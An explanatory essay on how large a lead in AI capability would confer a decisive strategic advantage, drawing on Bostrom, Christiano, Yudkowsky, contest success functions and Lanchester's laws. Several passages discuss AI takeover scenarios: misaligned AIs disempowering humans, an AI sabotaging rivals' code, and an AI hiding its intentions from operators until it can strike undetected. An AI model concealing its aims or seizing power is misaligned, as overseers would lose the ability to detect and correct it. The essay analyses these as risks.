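# How large a lead in AI capability would give a decisive strategic advantage

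## What a capability lead is, and what makes it decisive

A capability lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the distance between the strongest system and the systems behind it. Writers on AI strategy ask whether such a lead could grow until its holder could dominate everyone else, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). If two companies build similar AI systems but one reaches each level of ability six months before the other, it can do things during those six months that its rival cannot. Could it impose its will on that rival, on its own government, or on all governments and companies at once?

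The same lead in AI capability could be overwhelming against one opponent and nearly irrelevant against another. A company with a six-month lead might be able to take a rival's customers, and perhaps break into its computers. A government, though, has police, courts and the power to cut off the company's electricity, and a better model doesn't weaken any of these. A company trying to overpower the whole world would also face several nuclear arsenals.

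### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough technological and other superiority for "complete world domination" (Mateusz quotes the definition in full in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, distinguishes this advantage from one possible result of it, a "singleton". This is Bostrom's word for a single decision-making agency for the whole world, strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. The definition of the advantage concerns what its holder could do, so a holder could have it and never form a singleton.

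The usual illustration is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the atomic bomb. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both at times favoured a preventive war on the Soviet Union, as Ben Walker recounts in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. Walker, following Bostrom, gives three reasons why the United States never fought one: states rarely risk everything, no government can count on its own factions to keep supporting a conquest, and the killing would have been immense. Bostrom expects these reasons to restrain an AI system much less. It is not certain that the United States had a decisive advantage. In the discussion under Grace's notes, one reader doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

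Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, objects to counting an advantage that nobody would use. He requires that the holder have both the ability and a plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing its own development. On his test, a germ that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a chosen few might be decisive for a terrorist group but worthless to a democracy. His test makes sense for predicting what people will do. Bostrom's version, which leaves out political will, is easier to work with when asking how large a lead must be, because an election can change a country's will overnight without changing the gap between its AI and everyone else's.

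*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls an advantage decisive when its holder has a negligible chance of failing, and overwhelming when the holder would also suffer negligible losses. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field.) A country that could certainly defeat a nuclear power, but would lose two cities doing so, has a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one. Much writing about AI races conflates the two. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect the leader to neutralise its adversaries quickly and with little or no loss to itself. That is an overwhelming advantage in Delaney's sense, and it presumably requires a larger lead than an advantage that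 is decisive by Bostrom's definition.

### Who could hold it

Writers who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, are concerned that the AI itself would hold the decisive advantage. Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* starts from the moment when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, and distinguishes three cases that people tend to conflate. One agent may be able to do it alone, several may be able to do it only by coordinating, or many may each grab power for their own ends, with no common plan, and leave humans with none. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any single agent from reaching that position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to it. He is less hopeful about keeping groups of agents from reaching it, because the rest of the world will probably rely on some AI agents to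 hold others in check, and those agents might join forces.

A company is an odder candidate because, although it owns the system, it operates under a state that can monitor it or take it over. Bostrom thinks large powers may want to do both if they see very rapid AI progress coming. A company also sells its product. Grace notes that if customers around the world run copies for their own purposes, the copies together could outperform the rest of humanity and still rule nobody, since they do not act as one unit. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) describes the opposite possibility, in which Google follows the advice of a strategy AI until Google is too powerful for society to stop, while code that the AI wrote quietly sabotages other people's projects.

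Most of the policy debate is about states, especially the United States and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts in *The free world must prevail* that superintelligence will bring "a decisive military advantage", comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. A state already has an army, a treasury and territory, so it would need less from its AI than a company or a runaway program would, but it also has rivals who watch it closely.

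### Four measures of the same lead

People state the size of a lead in at least four ways, which can give different results. One is the time lead, or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. For the two companies above, it is six months. The time lead is easy to understand but hard to know in advance, because it requires forecasting someone else's progress.

The capability gap is the difference between what the leader and the follower can do at the same moment. A small gap on short tasks can become a large gap on long ones. Suppose the leader's system completes 98 of a hundred short tasks and the follower's completes 96, a difference most buyers would not notice. If a job consists of fifty such steps in a row, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent, then the leader's system finishes with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$ and the follower's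 with probability $0.96^{50} \approx 0.13$. The leader's system is nearly three times as likely to finish the job.

A third way to measure a lead is by resources, such as computing power, money and factories. Epoch AI, a research institute cited in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. If both companies' stocks of chips grew at that pace, with the follower six months behind, the leader would have about 1.8 times as much computing power ($2^{6/7}$). But the company with the better model may be behind on this measure, for example if the follower is a much bigger firm with four times the chips.

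A large lead on a test can amount to a tiny share of the world's resources. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's post, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, he added, the team would produce about ten trillion dollars' worth, only a modest fraction of total output. A reader objected that the team would not have to outproduce the world if it could overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere or steal what others make. Christiano answered that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else, and that he thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force. He did allow that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the economy, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources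 could find itself with 90 percent. That would require the change to take people by surprise, which he thought not too likely, and even less likely if people communicated and made decisions more clearly.

The remaining measure, the probability of winning, is closest to the definition of a decisive advantage and the hardest to estimate. It is meaningful only when we specify the opponent and what the two sides are fighting over. With the same system and the same six-month lead, the leading company might have a 90% chance of breaking into its rival's network and almost no chance of surviving a fight with its own government.

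### Frontier, takeoff and intelligence explosion

All these measures are relative to the frontier, the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, whether or not they have been released. Unreleased systems count because they may put a developer further ahead than public rankings suggest. The systems behind the frontier include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A lead over the best open-weight model is a lead over everyone with the computers to run it, including many governments, firms and criminals who could not train such a model themselves.

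The size of the capability gap that a time lead produces depends on the speed of progress. The passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability is usually called takeoff. Pimpale defines a fast takeoff as one lasting hours to weeks and a slow one as lasting months to years, so even a slow takeoff would be very quick by a defence ministry's standards. Bostrom once suggested, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the passage might take "days rather than years". Pimpale connects such expectations with an older picture of AI as a hand-written program that its makers, or the program itself, could revise quickly. Today's language models need long training runs, and extrapolating from these models, he expects a slow takeoff at best.

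People who predict a fast takeoff most often have an intelligence explosion in mind, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and the improved systems do that research better. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. The research organisation Forethought argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Whether AI research itself would keep accelerating depends on whether the improvement each generation of AI adds to the next outweighs diminishing returns, which make each further improvement harder to get. Some of the people who build AI systems are now considering this possibility. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter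 and colleagues, 2026) with academics including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

How large a capability gap six months creates between the two companies depends on the pace of progress. At a steady rate, the follower is always six months of ordinary improvement behind. If progress accelerates as the leader's AI takes over the research, the gap widens every week even if the follower stays exactly six months behind. In a slow takeoff, Pimpale expects several projects to improve rapidly side by side, none with a massive lead.

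### Why the required margin has no single value

The required margin is the smallest capability gap that would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage over a given opponent. It depends on the opponent because, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Similarly, Sotala writes that how much skill in biological warfare an attacker needs to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. He also argues that an AI would not have to surpass humans at everything. Superiority in one or a few "crucial capabilities" might be enough, and his candidates are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. A system could therefore be behind its rivals on a general test but ahead of them in the field that mattered.

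The size of the lead needed also depends on the actor's aim. An actor may need no lead at all to cause a catastrophe. Sotala points out that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. He coined the term "major strategic advantage" for the power to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of ten million deaths or more, to distinguish it from the power to rule. Disarming an opponent is harder, because an attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to disable missiles on land and submarines at sea, or shield its own people from whatever survives. Ruling is harder still, because the ruler has to defeat future challengers as well as present ones.

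Mateusz supports this last point with historical examples. The United States was by every measure more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts all three wars as failures. Industrial states have also failed to establish contact with the few dozen or few hundred inhabitants of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who violently resist visitors with stone-age technology. These examples are limited as evidence because the United States fought with only part of its strength, and a modern navy could take North Sentinel if its government stopped caring how many islanders died. They do show that the margin needed grows with the holder's scruples, and that a state seeking willing subjects needs a far larger margin than a machine whose only goal is to remove an obstacle.

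The lead an actor needs also depends on how much time it has. For every route to domination, Pimpale asks how long the actor would control the AI, which might be hours for a rogue employee and days for the officers of a military coup. A state that expects to keep its lead for five years can use the AI to build factories and weapons, so it might manage with a smaller lead than the employee would need. Rivals shorten the time for everyone. Sotala describes two AI systems that could each win if they prepared long enough, but that each know the other may move first. Either might strike early at poor odds because waiting would make the odds worse. An attempt at domination could therefore come before anyone has a large enough lead to succeed.

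Writers have given three answers to how large a decisive lead must be. The first is that being slightly more capable than everyone else is enough. The second is that the gap in ability must be wide. Delaney leans towards this view. He denies that there is a threshold that would automatically make a country supreme if it got there a week early, and says that China is unlikely to lose its standing if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. The third answer measures the lead in months. Its best-known source is Aschenbrenner, who, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, finds it plausible that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". This answer is compatible with either of the others, because a few months' lead is a slight edge while progress is steady but could become a wide gap once progress speeds up.

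## From a margin to a chance of winning: contest functions, force ratios and ratings

A lead in AI capability matters to its holder only so far as it raises the chance of winning. Economists call a rule that turns two sides' strengths into a probability of winning a contest success function. They used it early on to study lobbying, in which firms spend money to win a favour such as a monopoly, and have since applied it to lawsuits, elections, sport and war.

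### Strength as a ratio

The best-known contest function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980. If the attacker has strength $a$ and the defender has strength $d$, the attacker wins with probability

$$p = \frac{a^m}{a^m + d^m}$$

Equivalently, the odds of winning, $p/(1-p)$, equal $(a/d)^m$. The exponent $m$ is the contest's decisiveness, which *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the technology parameter. When $m$ is zero, each side wins half the time regardless of strength. As $m$ grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 1, however small its edge.

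| Decisiveness $m$ | Chance of winning with twice the strength | Chance of winning with 10% more strength | Strength ratio needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 52% | 99 to 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 55% | 10 to 1 |
| 4 | 94% | 59% | 3.2 to 1 |

The last column is the closest to a required margin, because a decisive advantage implies a small chance of failure. A 99 percent chance of winning takes a 99-fold superiority in one kind of contest and about a threefold superiority in another, so a claim that some ratio is or isn't decisive means little without a value for $m$. For a 10 percent edge to give that chance, $m$ would have to be about 48.

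How decisive a contest is depends mostly on how much luck it involves. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013), a review of the theory, shows how to derive Tullock's formula by multiplying each side's effort by a random factor and giving the prize to whoever performs better. The more the random factor varies, the lower $m$ is. In one example, a research tournament, several firms each run many experiments at once, and the firm with the best single idea gets the patent. Each experiment has the same chance of producing that idea, so $m$ is 1, and a firm that runs two thirds of the experiments has a two-thirds chance of winning.

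Repetition makes a contest more decisive. If the side with twice the strength wins a single round two times in three, it wins a best-of-seven series 83 percent of the time, the same as in a single contest with $m$ of about 2.3. So the stronger side should win a long war of many separate battles more reliably than a single raid, provided that luck in one battle doesn't carry over into the next.

### Strength as a difference

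In Tullock's formula a side that commits nothing loses for certain, even if its opponent commits almost nothing. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this wrong for many real conflicts. A country that surrenders rarely loses everything, because the victor finds it costly to locate and extract all the spoils. He proposed a function in which the gap between the two strengths counts instead of their ratio:

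$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d-a)}}$$

In this form, $k$ plays the role that $m$ plays in the ratio form. With $k$ at 0.04, one of the values he plots, a side with 120 units of strength beats a side with 100 about 69 percent of the time, and a side with 1,020 beats a side with 1,000 just as often. In the ratio form with $m$ at 2, the stronger side's chance is 59 percent in the first case and 51 percent in the second. So if both sides grow while the lead stays fixed, the stronger side's chance of winning stays the same in this form but falls in the ratio form.

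The choice of formula also affects whether anyone fights at all. In the ratio form peace is never stable, because if neither side has armed, the first to commit any force jumps from a 50 percent share to the whole prize. In the difference form both sides can do best by staying unarmed, or one side can submit while the other arms. In one of Hirshleifer's examples the prize is worth 400 to one party and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 units to the contest, and the second commits nothing but still ends up with 6.7 percent of the prize. (The $p$ in these formulas can stand for a share of the prize as well as a probability.) The ratio form would leave the second party with nothing, so it misses this obstacle to complete domination.

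Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit a nearly ideal battlefield that is uniform and fully visible, with weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to fit conflicts where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the victor tires. A contest for the whole world would have many refuges and much poor information, which seems to favour the difference form.

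### What the formulas take for granted

The economist Stergios Skaperdas worked out what one has to believe to accept either formula. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, starts from general conditions, which Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, a doctoral dissertation in economics, lists as five:

- Probability: the chances lie between zero and one and add up to one.
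- Monotonicity: more effort raises a party's own chance and lowers everyone else's.
- Anonymity: only effort counts, so two parties that swapped efforts would swap chances.
- Consistency: a contest among some of the parties follows the same kind of rule as a contest among all of them.
- Independence from irrelevant alternatives: the outcome between two parties doesn't depend on how strong a third party is.

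Together these conditions imply that each party's chance of winning is some increasing function of its own effort, divided by the sum of that function over all parties. Also requiring the chances to stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number gives the ratio form. Requiring instead that they stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's effort gives the difference form.

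Anonymity is doubtful when one side defends and the other attacks. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, handle this by giving each side its own coefficient. If the defender's coefficient is three times the attacker's, an attacker with equal forces wins a quarter of the time. Independence is doubtful in any race that bystanders care about, because a third country may join the weaker side or sell it weapons. Jia and colleagues report that some empirical research has found that independence fails in many real contests.

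Both formulas also assume that every contest has a winner. Another version allows draws, which Jia and Skaperdas explain by adding an imaginary third contestant, Nature, whose strength never changes and whose victory counts as a draw. If the leader's strength term is 4, the follower's is 1 and Nature's is 5, the leader wins 40 percent of the time, loses 10 percent and draws 50 percent. A draw does not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, so a favourable ratio of wins to losses can be badly misleading. In this example the leader is four times as likely to win as to lose, but it falls short of a decisive strategic advantage 60 percent of the time.

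### Ratings

Chess players measure strength with ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who designed the system. A player rated $R_A$ can expect this score against a player rated $R_B$:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of $10/11$, or about 91 percent, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 800 points gives about 99 percent.

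Elo's formula is Hirshleifer's difference form, with ratings in place of effort, and it is also Tullock's ratio form. If a player's strength is $a = 10^{R_A/400}$ and the opponent's is $d = 10^{R_B/400}$, the formula becomes $a/(a+d)$, which is the ratio form with $m$ equal to 1. For any $m$, a player's rating is $400\,m \log_{10}$ of strength, plus a constant, so doubling strength adds 120 points when $m$ is 1, 241 when it is 2 and 482 when it is 4. Jia and colleagues state the general result that the two forms are the same up to a logarithm. The forms therefore differ only in units, and someone who says that win rates depend on a ratio of computing power may be making the same claim as someone who says they depend on a difference in rating.

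Ratings are practical because strength can be inferred from results without being measured directly. Some public rankings of language models are built this way from users' votes between pairs of answers. In these rankings, a 100-point lead means that users prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64 percent of the time. That figure measures users' preferences and can't be used to estimate the chance of success in breaking into networks or running a war.

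Ratings depend on some strong assumptions. The game must stay the same, so that last year's results are still relevant this year. There must also be many games, because an Elo rating moves by only a small step after each result. A player who suddenly became 400 points stronger would have to play dozens of games before the rating caught up. The results must also connect the players. Jia and colleagues give Ford's condition that, however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. If one player has won every game, no finite rating fits, since a higher one always fits better. Anyone who assigns ratings to nations, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has, must rely on judgement in place of the game records used in chess.

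The last assumption is that skill lies on a single scale. If A beats B 70 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent and C beats A 70 percent, all three will end up with the same rating, and the formula will predict a 50 percent chance for each side in every match, when the true chances are 70 and 30. Conflicts between states could easily have this structure. One country might be able to hack another at will and still be vulnerable to a blockade by it.

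### Numbers against quality: Lanchester's laws

A rating also doesn't show how much of a competitor's strength comes from quality and how much from numbers. For an AI developer, a better model improves each copy, while more computing power allows more copies. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester analysed the same trade-off during the First World War by modelling battles as two forces wearing each other down.

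Let $x$ and $y$ be the numbers on each side. Each unit of $x$ destroys enemy units at rate $\varphi$, and each unit of $y$ does so at rate $\kappa$. If every fighter can aim at any enemy, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\kappa y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\varphi x$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $\varphi x\,dx = \kappa y\,dy$, and integrating shows that $\varphi x^2 - \kappa y^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. The $x$ side wins if $\varphi x_0^2 > \kappa y_0^2$ at the start. Fighting strength is therefore quality times the square of numbers, which is called the square law. A side outnumbered $n$ to 1, as one facing a coalition might be, must be more than $n^2$ times as effective per unit to win, which means more than nine times as effective against triple its numbers and more than a hundred times against tenfold numbers.

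The other law covers fighting in which numbers can't concentrate in this way. If both sides fire blindly into the area where the enemy is, a larger force does more damage but also offers more targets, so losses depend on both numbers:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\kappa xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\varphi xy$$

Now $\varphi x - \kappa y$ stays constant, so a side outnumbered $n$ to 1 needs just over $n$ times the effectiveness to win. This is the linear law. When 2,000 units fight 1,000 of equal quality to the end, the larger force loses 1,000 under the linear law but only about 270 under the square law.

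If the leading company fought a rival with four times as many chips using swarms of drones, and each chip could steer the same number of drones, the leader's drones would have to be more than 16 times as effective to win under the square law and more than four times as effective under the linear law. A leader with the better model should therefore prefer fights in which the other side can't use its greater numbers, such as a break-in that only has to succeed once.

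Neither law includes chance. Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's battles are the limiting case of the ratio form as $m$ goes to infinity, where the force that is stronger after adjusting for quality is certain to win. The laws are best used to find the point at which both sides have an equal chance of winning, and they don't show how fast the odds shift on either side of it.

### Three to one, and what happened in battles

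A military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. If three to one is the break-even ratio, a dug-in defender is nine times as effective per unit as the attacker under Lanchester's square law and three times as effective under his linear law. It is less clear whether the rule describes an even chance of success or a high one. If three to one gives an even chance and decisiveness is 2, a 90 percent chance of success takes nine to one.

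Political scientists have used the same kind of ratio to define the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to succeed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote a definition on which the balance is 3:1 if a state must spend $3 million to defeat one that has spent $1 million on defense. They object that this implies $6 million would just suffice against $2 million, though the ratio may change as investment grows. They also object that it treats sufficient investment as guaranteeing victory. They suggest first fixing a level of expected success, then asking what ratio achieves it against a given defender.

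Evidence from battles gives reasons to distrust any fixed force ratio. Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel who built a large database of historical battles, examined 81 engagements between Allied and German forces in 1943 and 1944. According to Hwang, he concluded that the Germans consistently got more fighting power out of their forces, and he stressed morale and leadership. Hwang reports that the political scientist Stephen Biddle went further in *Military Power* (2004), arguing that an army's doctrine and tactics, which he calls force employment, are a key determinant of the results of modern wars, and that superior numbers can sometimes be almost irrelevant.

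Technology doesn't obviously predict victory better than numbers do. Rotte and Schmidt's *On the Production of Victory* (2002) analyses battles from 1600 to 1973 and describes its results as contrary to the recent literature's emphasis on technology. By Biddle's argument, an army with much better AI could waste it through poor tactics, as armies have wasted other good equipment. But AI might also improve planning and coordination, and then the lead would work through the factor missing from counts of soldiers and weapons.

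Such questions are harder to settle because the data so far don't show which contest function is right. Hwang, who estimated several functions on seventeenth-century European battles and on battles of the Second World War, found no consensus in the literature about which form is more plausible. Jia and Skaperdas note that very few people have estimated the functions on warfare, and that Dupuy's data cover battalion-level engagements that mostly lasted a day or less. Even abundant data may not help. Jia and colleagues describe a comparison of rival formulas on the 1986 season of baseball's National League, which found little difference between them, and a survey that concluded that distinguishing them would take an unrealistic amount of data.

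For most purposes this hardly matters, because the formulas nearly agree when contests are close. But they diverge when one side is far ahead, as it would be with a decisive advantage. For example, Hirshleifer's curve and the probit, a similar formula that assumes normally distributed luck, can both be adjusted so that a certain gap in strength gives an 80 percent chance of winning. At five times that gap, the leader's chance of losing is about one in 1,000 on Hirshleifer's curve and about one in 77,000 on the probit. Delaney's test for a decisive advantage is a negligible chance of failure, and the data leave that chance more uncertain than the odds in close contests.

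### A new move in an old game

All these formulas treat a lead as having more of something both sides have, but an AI system might let its owner do something new. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studies this case in *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (September 2026), using the children's game. Dynamite is an extra move that beats rock and paper and loses to scissors. If both players have it, paper becomes obsolete and the game is as even as before.

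If only one player has dynamite, that player wins on average one more game than they lose in every nine, a score of 55.6 percent instead of 50 if draws count as half. The gain is small because the other player adapts. Without dynamite, each player uses every move a third of the time. A player facing dynamite uses scissors, the only move that beats it, four times in nine. The player with dynamite gains by playing rock more often to beat the scissors, and plays dynamite only a third of the time. In larger games, dynamite is often among the least used moves. Its value comes from what the opponent must do to guard against it, so counting how often a country uses its best AI would be a poor way to measure the value of its lead.

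Lohn then considers larger games. In one with seven moves on each side, dynamite beats three of the opponent's moves, draws with three and loses to one. It adds one extra win in 35 games, for a win rate of 51.4 percent. By Lohn's formula, if there are still four moves that dynamite fails to beat, the gain can never exceed about three extra wins in 100 games, however many other moves it beats. Turning its three draws into wins, which leaves one move it can't beat, would raise the gain to one extra win in eight. Removing weaknesses therefore raises the win rate far more than adding strengths does. Even so, a new move with a single weakness gives its owner a win rate of little more than 56 percent however many moves it beats, while a move with no weakness wins every round.

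In this game, improving a capability brings small and shrinking gains until the opponent has no counter left, and then the win rate jumps from 56 percent to 100. A nuclear-armed opponent's submarines might be such a last counter. A leader whose AI defeats every other defence could have a modest advantage for years and then gain a decisive one with a single further advance. Someone watching the leader's win rate would have little warning.

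A rival can also hold a weaker version of the new move, which is more likely with AI. Lohn gives the rival a dynamite that beats two moves, while the leader's beats three. The result depends on which two moves the rival's dynamite beats. With one choice, the leader's gain shrinks from one win in 35 to one in 45. With another, the rival comes out ahead by one win in 56, because that choice removes moves that threaten its own dynamite and that the leader's dynamite can't replace. A follower with a less capable AI system could in principle do better than the leader by aiming it at the right targets.

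In the model, both players know exactly what the new move does and have already worked out the best reply. Against someone who hadn't heard of dynamite and still played each original move a third of the time, its holder could throw dynamite every round and win two rounds in three. The result also depends on there being only one new move, and a system that improved all its owner's options would be harder to counter. Lohn presents the game as a starting point for asking how the real world differs, and mentions elsewhere in the paper that AI may also give advantages in information, in moving first and in quantity.

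### A contest that happens once

Using any of these models to work out how large a lead must be requires numbers, and the most important ones are missing. Nobody knows how a gap between two AI systems translates into a gap in fighting strength, or how decisive a contest between states with advanced AI would be, and there has been no such contest from which to estimate either. Estimation is difficult even for ordinary contests. Jia and colleagues note that researchers can't observe effort, so they use stand-ins such as troop numbers or casualties, and that nobody has a good way to add morale, intelligence and logistics to the total.

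How hard competitors try also depends on the score. In a study of professional basketball, Jia removed every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. He also dropped games after March 31, when some teams have nothing left to play for. This makes sense in a study of how effort produces wins. In a race for a decisive advantage, however, the response to a large lead is much of what one wants to predict. Rivals may give up, spend far more, seize the leader's assets or strike early. A formula that takes both sides' strengths as given leaves out these responses.

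A struggle for control of the world would also happen at most a few times, under rules the participants could change during it, so nobody could earn a rating in it. With one trial, even a correct probability would be hard to check. If a government put its chance of winning at 90 percent and lost, the estimate could still have been right, since it implies a loss one time in ten.

Uncertainty about strength can make a government more willing to risk war. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor 2024) models a government that offers a rebel group a share of the country's resources before either side knows how strong the rebels will be. The government offers enough to guarantee peace when the uncertainty is small, but prefers to risk war when it is large. The model has a single round and no later chance to renegotiate, so it matches a one-time contest more closely than a rating does. If the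 result carries over to AI, two states that can't judge each other's AI may be more likely to fight than two states that know which of them is ahead.

The models are more useful for seeing what an argument about leads depends on. The stronger side should seek decisive contests, where its superiority counts most, and the weaker side should seek noisy contests or refuges. Much of the disagreement about AI leads may result from some people picturing a decisive contest, such as a battle between automated armies in open country, and others a noisy one, such as an occupation.

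They also show why a larger lead may not make victory certain. If a leader is ten times as strong as its rival and decisiveness is 2, the ratio form gives it a 99 percent chance of winning. Now suppose there is one chance in five that the leader is wrong about what its AI can do in a real conflict, and that the fight would then be even. Its chance of winning falls to 89 percent. Making it a hundred times as strong as its rival raises that only to 90 percent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the doubt about its AI. A leader in this position would gain more by testing its capability than by widening its lead. But a test may reveal the capability to the rival, and in Lohn's three-move game a rival who knows about dynamite removes two thirds of the gain from surprise.

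## Whether a slight edge could be enough or only a wide gap

In Lohn's game, the owner of the new move gained little until the opponent had no counter left, and then won every round. People who think a slight edge in AI could be decisive expect AI capability to work similarly, while people who think it would take a wide gap do not. The three numbered views below are reconstructions of their arguments, since few writers state any of them in full.

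### The absolute-threshold view

On this view the leader wins by getting somewhere first, and the distance to the next competitor hardly matters.

1. At some level of capability, AI can carry out a move that defeats every opponent with less capable AI.
2. Opponents just below that level can neither block the move nor undo it.
3. The leader reaches the level first and finishes the move before a rival gets there.
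4. So the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage on arrival, however narrow the capability gap.

Premise 3 sets a minimum time lead. If the move takes three weeks, a two-week lead isn't enough. Above that minimum, a company a month ahead is as well placed as one five years ahead.

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the best-known early proponents of this view, though neither puts it quite this way. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that if takeoff lasts only days or weeks, one project will probably finish it before any other begins. In that case a small lead in time is decisive because it becomes an enormous gap in capability, so his argument doesn't depend on premise 2.

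Yudkowsky comes closer to defending premise 2. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he went through Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) line by line. One of his examples is an AI that wants to act against its operators. If it can hide only 95 percent of what its actions mean, it does nothing, because it expects the operators to catch it. If it can hide everything, it strikes. A slight improvement in its ability to hide therefore takes it from doing nothing to attacking, and the operators get no warning from the weaker system.

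He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, whose multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk to about one 22,000th of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold. He also says that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology of humans but less than 10 percent of the impact on their environment.

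These examples make it believable that a small technical improvement could have a huge effect. They are weaker support for premise 2, because a reactor has no opponent and chimpanzees can't defend themselves nearly as well as humans can. Only the hidden AI example involves someone trying to stop the AI, and the operators aren't described as having a nearly equal AI of their own.

### The no-threshold view

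Christiano's essay is the usual source for the opposite view. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces that view to the economist Robin Hanson, some of whose arguments Christiano revisited.

1. Before anyone builds AI that could overpower the world, someone will build AI that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI gives its owner nearly as much economic and military power.
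3. Rivals see what each new system can do, and respond by improving their own AI and their defenses.
4. So the leader's advantage grows gradually and stays modest, unless something stops rivals from responding.

Christiano supports premise 1 partly with an economic argument. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could only transform it, because the owner would have collected six months of enormous profits. He therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky responds by asking which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also expects regulation to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, regardless of what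 it could do in principle.

Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes guessing at Christiano's reasoning, gives the clearest account of what premise 2 implies for a fight. The runners-up have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can fight back somewhat effectively. They also soon reach the level the leader had when the fight began, although the leader has advanced further by then. This argument works only if the leader can't win quickly. A runner-up that needs four months to reach the leader's starting level gets no benefit from doing so if the leader can win in one.

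In comments under Katja Grace's notes, Christiano did not deny that very fast progress could be decisive, but he saw little reason to think AI exceptional without it. According to Issawiki, he would probably also expect a sudden victory if a self-improving AI appeared in today's world, where nobody else has anything like it. He and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about whether the leader will ever face a world that unprepared.

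Grace gives another reason to doubt it. Until an AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, most of its progress comes from outside the project, which suggests that outsiders are improving about as fast. The Global Priorities Project likewise expects a slow takeoff to give competitors time to develop comparable alternatives. It adds that commercial developers would probably license copies to others, which would keep power closer to its existing balance, at least in the short term.

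### The gap view

On the gap view, AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, but not over an opponent whose AI is only slightly behind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues for this view by numbering levels of capability, with today's frontier at level 1, the next at level 2, and so on. People who want their country to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) seem to imagine some level N at which AI dominates everyone at level N−1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it plausible that no single step gives that dominance, and that a decisive advantage might instead require being at level 30 while competitors are at level 15.

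1. Opponents use their own AI to defend themselves, so the leader's power over them depends on what their AI can do.
2. AI one level behind can do most of what the leader's AI can do.
3. So no single step gives a decisive strategic advantage.
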